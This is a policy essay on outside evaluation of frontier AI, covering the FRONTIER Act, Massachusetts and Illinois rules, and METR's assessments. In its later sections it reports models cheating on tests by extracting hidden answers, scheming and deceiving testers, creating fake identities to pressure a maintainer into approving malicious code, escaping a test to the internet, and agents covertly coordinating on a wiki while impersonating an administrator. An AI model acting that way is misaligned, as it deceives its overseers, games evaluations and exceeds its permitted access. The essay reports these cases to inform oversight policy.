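One objection to compliance audits is that they reward vague promises. Illinois requires a company to describe how it approaches each subject and fines it for breaking its own framework, so a precise commitment creates a legal risk that a vague one does not.

Suppose that before the first audit, Larch takes its lawyers' advice and replaces the 90% rule with "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk, informed by testing." When the filter later blocks only 850 requests, the auditor has no number to compare with the result. Larch passes because it held a meeting, discussed the tests and called the safeguard appropriate. Under the old wording, the same conduct would have led to a public finding of a breach and perhaps a fine. The prospect of an audit has made Larch's framework worse, and outsiders now learn less from reading it.

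A developer could also put its strict promises in a separate voluntary policy, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and have the auditor check a framework that promises little.

The incentive is clear from the act's wording, but how strongly companies will respond is unclear because the Illinois framework duty has not yet begun. Some factors counter the incentive. As in California, a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework, so the public would at least see a later retreat from 90%. Large customers may prefer a supplier with specific commitments. Auditors may also resist vague commitments, because professional standards generally require criteria clear enough for different auditors to apply similarly. A careful audit firm might refuse to certify compliance with "appropriate", although the act does not specify what would happen then.

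A regulator could address this more directly by setting minimum contents for frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to issue minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The official could require every safeguard to have a measurable target, a description of the test and a rule for what happens after a failure. Larch's lawyers could not then replace the 90% figure with a vague adjective. Illinois's framework provisions give no agency a similar power, though the state's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the act in a yearly report, first due by 1 January 2029. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California has to make as it implements SB 53.

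The EU has gone further in specifying what a framework must contain. It requires measurable tiers and has begun to explain the Code's vaguer phrases. Signatories promise, for instance, to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk. A company might satisfy that phrase alone with an organisation chart, but the Code divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It presumes that a company has met the requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties by drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist. An auditor can mark most items on such a list as met or unmet without the regulator having to decide how dangerous a model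 may be.

Requiring minimum contents makes a framework less vague but does little to prevent low standards. If the rules require a number, Larch can write 50%, meet it easily and pass every audit. The number would at least be public, so journalists and customers could compare it with a rival's 99.9%. A regulator could also set the number itself, but it would then have to decide what is safe enough, an argument that supporters of compliance audits hoped to avoid. The FRONTIER Act leaves that judgement to a licensed evaluator, and only for developers that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

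## The case for licensed evaluators who judge whether safeguards are adequate

A compliance auditor can report that Larch's filter met the 90% rule but can't say whether 90% is enough. Larch has a commercial reason to think it is, and a legislature or a small agency may not know. Supporters of licensed evaluators want the government to state how much safety it expects and license private specialists to judge whether each company meets that expectation. The government could revoke a specialist's licence.

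### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. It would set the outcomes it wanted and license only regulators whose methods seemed likely to achieve them. Each company would choose among the licensed regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes. Officials would oversee a few regulators and revoke the license of any that let its clients fall short.

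Legal services in England and Wales work a little like this. A public board oversees several approved regulators, and a firm that handles house sales can choose between two of them.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could opt in to the standards of a licensed private body, and in return the law would shield it from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned similar ideas into model legislation for the states, in which the licensed bodies are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Developers would again opt in voluntarily, in exchange for a legal advantage if sued.

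The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, uses Fathom's name for the evaluators, but it requires the largest developers to be assessed and gives them no such shield.

Hadfield and Clark object to company standards mainly on democratic grounds. A company that regulates itself doesn't have to answer to the public, however expert its staff, whereas a licensed evaluator answers to an official who can put it out of business. An evaluator may also examine several developers and see that one has solved a problem that another calls unsolvable.

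Supporters of licensed private evaluators argue that legislatures and ordinary regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. A private evaluator can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies and can drop an outdated test without a new regulation. Public bodies can start with few staff, as the EU's evaluation unit did with 36 people when its powers took effect. Several evaluators using different methods may also catch faults that one agency with one method would miss.

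But an agency that knows too little to regulate AI companies may also know too little to choose good evaluators. Hadfield and Clark's answer depends on outcomes being easier to judge than methods. That is plausible for driverless cars, because a government can set a maximum number of injuries per million miles and count them. Counting AI-assisted epidemics would not work as well, because an evaluator could approve weak safeguards for ten years without a disaster and have the same record as a careful rival.

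The market would also be small, since probably fewer than ten companies meet the FRONTIER Act's size test for licensed assessment. Losing one client could therefore hurt an evaluator badly. The bill makes some allowance for this by requiring the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the number of evaluators, their ability to meet demand and their independence from the industry.

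### Getting and losing a licence

The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant must submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it will use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
- how it will prescribe repairs and check that the developer has made them;
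- how it will keep its methods up to date as models and companies change; and
- the qualifications of its staff, along with any subcontractors it means to use.

The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers can advise on these decisions. Subcontracting could be important, since few organisations know both virology and network security. An evaluator can hire a specialist laboratory for the virology but remains responsible for the whole assessment.

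These plans would contain many of the actual standards. If an evaluator writes that a biology filter must withstand a hundred rewordings of a request, and the Under Secretary approves the plan, Larch will have to meet that test for as long as it uses that evaluator. Another evaluator could win approval for a different test.

The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if a change compromises its independence, if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if it fails in its other duties under the section. Under the most demanding ground, an evaluator also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make that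 repair.

That rule gives an evaluator a strong reason to put bad news in writing. It may also encourage long lists of cautious recommendations, since an evaluator that has warned about everything is harder to blame. Someone also has to discover that the safeguards were inadequate, preferably before a disaster happens. Under the bill, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, so a second evaluator could repeat the first one's work. Of the bill's provisions, this comes closest to providing the measurable outcomes that the theory relies on, and its value depends on how often officials use it.

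The duty to hire an evaluator begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such evaluator were licensed on 1 January 2028, developers that already met the size test would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified.

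### One assessment, day by day

Suppose Larch has grown large enough for the rule to cover it. Its evaluator can request unredacted documents, records, interviews with staff and access to systems. Larch can impose security measures, but they must be narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets, and the evaluator must describe in its report any material limits on its access. The assessment covers both the models Larch sells and those it uses only internally.

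The evaluator decides how often to report but must do so at least once every six months. In this example, it finds that people who keep rewording a request can get past the filter. It recommends that Larch block 99% of dangerous requests and close an account after two refusals.

| Day | Date | What the bill requires | What happens at Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March 2029 | The evaluator sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time | The report calls the filter inadequate and recommends the two repairs |
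| 14 | 15 March | The developer tells the evaluator what it has done or will do | Larch offers to block 97% and close accounts after five refusals |
| 21 | 22 March | Within seven days of that reply, the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether it is adequate | The opinion is that Larch's offer falls short |
| 30 | 31 March | The developer files a response with the Under Secretary, including the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report | Larch files and publishes |
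| 184 | 1 September | The next report is due | The evaluator tests the filter again |

The evaluator bases the opinion on the chance that someone gets past the safeguards within a given number of tries. If each try has an independent 3% chance of success, a person with five tries has about a 14% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97⁵). With a 1% chance per try and two tries, the figure is about 2%.

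Larch receives the report at the same time as the government, so it has no formal opportunity to soften a draft. But the public might never see the evaluator's opinion of Larch's reply, because the duty to publish covers the original report, while the opinion goes to the Under Secretary.

Larch could also decline to do more. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator, grant access, respond or publish, but sets no fine for rejecting the evaluator's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules might close the gap. Until then, a finding of inadequacy puts pressure on a developer mainly through publicity and official attention.

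### Urgent reports and emergency orders

A six-month cycle is slow when a new way past a filter can spread overnight. If an evaluator concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds, or that the repairs it recommended would no longer be enough, it has seven days to send a supplementary report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the evaluator has another seven to give its opinion. The developer's filing is due 21 days after it receives the supplementary report.

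Suppose someone publishes a phrasing on 10 May that gets past Larch's filter nearly every time, and the evaluator decides the same day that its March recommendations are out of date. The evaluator's report is due by 17 May, and if it takes the full week, Larch's filing is due by 7 June. If the evaluator also decides that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 13 May.

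The Secretary, not the evaluator, can order the company to suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use. The first order is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. Larch would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

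Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Larch couldn't escape it by retraining the same system under another name. The bill also bars other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

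A safeguard can be inadequate without creating an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines only as one that is "present or impending". A filter that a patient attacker can beat half the time is seriously flawed, but it may not be an emergency when nobody is known to be attacking. An evaluator could therefore report the same inadequate safeguard every six months without giving the Secretary clear grounds to act. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Massachusetts proposal requires a company to wait for an evaluator's approval before releasing a model.

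### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The bill accepts safeguards if they are "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Larch's evaluator therefore could not call the filter inadequate just because a better one was available.

One way to apply this is to put the benefits and harms in dollars. Suppose Larch's model is worth $20 billion a year to the people who use it, and the evaluator's worst plausible case is an epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, close to the values US regulators use, that is a loss of $10 trillion. The benefits then outweigh the risk if the model's yearly chance of causing the epidemic is below 1 in 500.

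Nobody can measure that chance. One careful expert might estimate it at 1 in 100,000, which makes the expected loss $100 million a year, and another at 1 in 100, which makes it $100 billion a year. Larch passes easily on the first estimate and fails badly on the second.

The effect of a repair is easier to estimate. A person who tried ten times had about a 52% chance of getting through the old filter, and would have about a 2% chance with the recommended repairs. If every attacker behaved like this one and could not open new accounts, the repairs would reduce the danger from this kind of misuse by the same factor, about 26, whatever the danger was to begin with.

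This kind of evidence matters surprisingly little under the bill's definition. At a middle estimate of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss with the old filter is $1 billion a year. Larch's benefits are 20 times larger, so the old filter passes. Repairs costing $30 million a year would prevent about $960 million in expected losses, and most people would think it reckless to refuse them. But the bill refers to recommending necessary corrective actions, and these repairs aren't necessary for the benefits to outweigh the risk, so a very useful model could keep careless safeguards.

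An evaluator could avoid this result by reading "ensure" strictly and requiring benefits to outweigh risk even on the most pessimistic credible estimate. At 1 in 100, Larch fails with the old filter and passes only with the repairs, which cut the expected loss from $100 billion to about $3.8 billion. The evaluator would still have to decide which pessimists are credible, and it would do better to write a rule for that into its plan before seeing a client's results.

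The benefits are uncertain too. If Larch's customers could switch to a rival's model that was nearly as good, the world might lose only $1 billion a year without Larch, and the repaired filter would fail on the pessimistic estimate. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the whole $20 billion or only the extra $1 billion, or how to account for benefits that go mostly to customers and shareholders while the risk falls on everyone. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could settle some of these questions. If the rules leave them open, two licensed evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the one more likely to approve it.

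The test at least obliges someone outside the company to write down an estimate and defend it.

### The Massachusetts provision

Massachusetts would require frequent outside assessments without defining what counts as adequate. According to Mendelsohn, the frontier AI rules are in Section 164 of S.3228. The evaluation duty comes from Amendment 471, which the Senate adopted, according to Senator Will Brownsberger's summary, *Economic Development Bill*. The amendment's text is in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

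Each large developer would first publish its own risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report must cover the models the company has released and any internal model with materially greater capabilities. It must contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger.

An outside evaluator would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. It would examine whether the models could automate AI research, and whether that would make other dangers worse or harder to monitor. It would also review the company's risk report, including how sound the reasoning is and why anything was redacted, and state whether it disagreed. The evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and could question the company, which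 would have to give reasonable answers. A developer could divide the work among several evaluators, for example one for biology and another for hacking.

None of this depends on the developer's own guidelines. At Larch, the evaluator could ignore the 90% rule, test the filter as an attacker would, and report that the evidence suggests a moderate biological risk, though Larch calls it low. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's evaluators, this evaluator would not have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk. That avoids a very difficult calculation, but it means no particular finding counts as a failure.

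The evaluator itself would publish the report, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering it to the company. As Ryan notes, the state could not use the findings to halt development. The provision therefore relies on others, such as customers, insurers, journalists and legislators, to react. This may work, since a company that has told investors its risk is low would not want an evaluator to publish a signed report that disagrees. But a developer willing to accept the criticism could continue as before.

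The timetable is tight, and the reporting and evaluation schedules may not match. A developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and be evaluated at least once every 120 days. If it updates its risk report every 180 days, it will need two evaluations per report, or about four a year. It could reduce this to three by updating the report every 120 days.

Evaluations would become mandatory on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first became large enough, whichever was later. But companies would have 180 days from the act's effective date to post their first risk reports, so the first evaluators might have no risk report to review. The attorney general would have a year to draw up a plan that includes publishing standards for evaluators' qualifications and exploring a licensing system. For perhaps the first year, evaluators would therefore need no license and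 face no published state standard of competence, although each would have to certify its independence to the attorney general. Unlike the Massachusetts proposal, the FRONTIER Act would put licensing before evaluations, and its first report could be years away.

### A few weeks left

The House passed its economic development bill, without the AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. The Senate passed its version early on 24 July. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) describes it as part of a borrowing package with a controversial change to a tax rebate law attached. Mendelsohn reports that each chamber appointed three negotiators on 30 July. One is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

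The negotiators have until the session ends on 5 January 2027, and the AI provision could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In November, House majority leader Michael Moran said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then outstanding (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Aaron Michlewitz, a negotiator who leads the House budget committee, gave a similar warning in December, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, who left the safeguards out of her original proposal, would also have to agree to them.

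The FRONTIER Act has even less time, because a new Congress begins on 3 January and the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed by then. The sponsors come from both parties, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, gives their reasons. Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, both want a single national standard. Erin Houchin, another Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week and said such incidents shouldn't stay secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the bill imperfect but an important first step.

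### Where the companies stand

According to Ryan, Anthropic supports the Massachusetts text and calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google and OpenAI oppose it.

Anthropic's support fits both its stated view that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers and its commercial position. Anthropic already writes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report that Massachusetts would require looks much like it, so rivals would have more new work to do. Anthropic's employees have also donated to the people deciding the matter, including nearly $10,000 to the House Speaker, Ron Mariano, and about $9,000 to Michlewitz in August, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). *Anthropic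 Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that their donations to Massachusetts candidates and committees had passed $64,000 by late October. These gifts came from individuals and prove nothing about the merits of the text, but they are a reason not to treat the company as neutral.

Besides complaining about inconsistent state rules, OpenAI warns that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators fear. Frequent reviews would take time from staff who could be working on a release. But the amendment ties evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports, and it does not require a company to hold back a model until an evaluator has finished. A model released the day after an evaluation might go about four months before an outsider examined it. OpenAI's warning would be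 a stronger objection to a law that required approval before release.

OpenAI has been more receptive to federal legislation. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with legislators in Washington. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The federal bill could lead to an order to shut down a model, while the Massachusetts bill could not, so OpenAI evidently doesn't object to every strong form of outside scrutiny. The federal bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and evaluation duties on developers, giving the company the uniform rule it wants.

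### California's next step

California has already created part of the legal basis for licensed evaluators. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop.

On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, with the Assembly's speaker as a co-author. The bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

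A second bill introduced the same day, SB 27, goes well beyond evaluation. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would limit the share of computing power that developers devote to AI research, delay the use of new models in that research, and potentially let the government cap how fast AI capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports this bill too, though he writes that he would not have a year earlier.

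## What the voluntary system has delivered

A mandate is worthwhile only if it improves on what companies already do without one. Researchers have tried to measure these voluntary efforts by scoring companies on their promises. The record of outside tests is also growing. Many of these tests were done by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has examined frontier models with their developers' help since 2023.

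### Scores for promises and frameworks

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed marking scheme based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

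A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences private, and a marker who relies on public documents can't tell whether a company is secretive or careless. A company can also earn marks by describing a programme that works badly.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from each of the 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company quantified the risk it would accept or named the capability at which it would stop development.

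These marks depend on what the assessors think a good framework contains. Someone who believes the science is too young to set fixed numbers would not deduct points for leaving them out. The study also assessed only documents, so Larch would have earned credit for its 90% rule whether or not its filter met it. The companies have since rewritten much of this material.

These revisions make it harder to judge the companies by counting kept promises. With competitors in mind, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause and OpenAI made its requirements adjustable. Neither company broke a promise by changing it in public. But Anthropic's commitment to pause mattered most if capable models arrived while rivals were close behind, and Anthropic gave it up in roughly that situation. A company's record of keeping easy promises is therefore weak evidence that it will keep a difficult one.

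### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began a much closer examination of one company, Anthropic, to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. The assessment bears on a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the doubling is measured against the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and that the threshold applies once Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

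METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

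The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received the models themselves. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company could be fined for refusing an evaluator access.

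Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is a composite of many benchmark scores, which METR estimated had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

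Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, however, that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put the boost to their own work at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

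Anthropic published its August Risk Report just as METR started work. The public version called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

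The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and the public wording fitted Anthropic's central estimate. But the policy attaches consequences to reaching 2, and readers of the public report would have thought the company was safely below it, when the private report suggested it was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

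Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

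Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger if that research is already accelerating dangerously. A regulator might have made many of the same cuts. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and Anthropic alone decided on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for allowing the investigation but regrets that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing, and wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

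Anthropic changed its public position on the threshold within weeks. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. In early November, the company warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on 5 November, and Cotra wrote the next day that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to declare the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

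METR may have influenced that decision, but the first warning to investors came before METR's findings were public. Anthropic made both statements, including the clearest admission in the episode, in a securities filing. The law required that filing, and a misleading account of a known risk in it can lead to lawsuits.

### Tests before release

Most outside tests are much shorter. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, leaving out a few such as those on Anthropic's Mythos models. For 12 of the 15, METR worked with the developer, which was always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

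For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days and ran five tasks. Ten business days is half the time that the European Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most tests.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 described external testing as consistent with the company's conclusion that the model had not reached the automated-research threshold. But METR had written that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold. Although both statements can be true, a customer who read only Anthropic's summary could easily think that an outsider had checked whether the model had reached the threshold.

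Short tests can also fail to show how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to find the limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but did not find one. It judged from the available evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

The test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in a different way. METR (2026) had access to the final model, to a version without some of its usual restrictions, and to the model's unedited written reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted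 as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

METR trusted neither figure. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the write-up. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability."

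Outsiders have had a more visible effect when they reviewed a company's reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The following May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, and expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

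Some outside findings have led companies to change a model or a safeguard. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the warning in its system card, worked further on the model and released a later version. The same year, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

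In 2026, one employee each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

These improvements suggest that companies want to know about faults. But most of the repairs were quick, and Apollo tested a version that Anthropic was still working on. The cases are weaker evidence of what a company would do if an outsider found a fault that took six months to repair while a rival was about to launch, and none of the testers had the power to delay a release.

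Government testers make mistakes too. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and published an account of the incident.

### When companies act on their own

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

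No law required the pause, and eleven days is a meaningful loss for a company in a close race. This is evidence against critics' claim that commercial pressure always wins. OpenAI also acted faster than most regulators could have. But before the pause, the Hugging Face breach had already shown that an OpenAI model could escape a test, and the company had still been training with a route to the internet. OpenAI also decided for itself when the new controls were good enough to resume.

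Companies have also published unflattering information that they could have kept private. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the programs that filter dangerous requests. The gap led it to revise its view of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, valued this one for disclosing alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to reveal. His view presumes that the company did not silently leave out the worst.

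Other news has reached the public late. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks, at one point impersonating an administrator. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before anyone announced it. Outsiders who had only the company's publications from those months would have had no reason to ask about it.

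### Dependence on consent

METR has tried to make its work less dependent on any one company's approval. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. The report assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

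This information is useful because tests at release can miss the danger from agents already working inside the companies. The four companies also had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They could still redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

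METR openly described the compromises it made to keep good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A careful evaluator might drop such a claim anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. But in its later work at Anthropic, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that, although one that depended on being paid by the company would still have a financial reason to soften its criticism.

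Defenders of the voluntary system are right that no statute produced any of this. Anthropic let METR study confidential research data for eleven weeks and publish a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's own. A company facing fines might have sent lawyers to the interviews and handed over only what the law required. Some of the candour in these reports probably depends on goodwill, which a badly written mandate could destroy.

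Outsiders know the most about the companies that cooperate most, including their faults. Anthropic looks worse for its missing survey answer and its cautious wording about a factor of two because it let METR read the underlying documents. A company that refused would have no such findings against it. Optional testing therefore gives a poor picture of the industry, even when each test is done honestly. In METR's four-company study, any participant could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

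## Whether outside evaluators can measure the danger

A legal duty would let evaluators test models from uncooperative companies, but it would not improve the tests. Even an independent evaluator with all the access it requests can reach the wrong answer, because it is much easier to show through testing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

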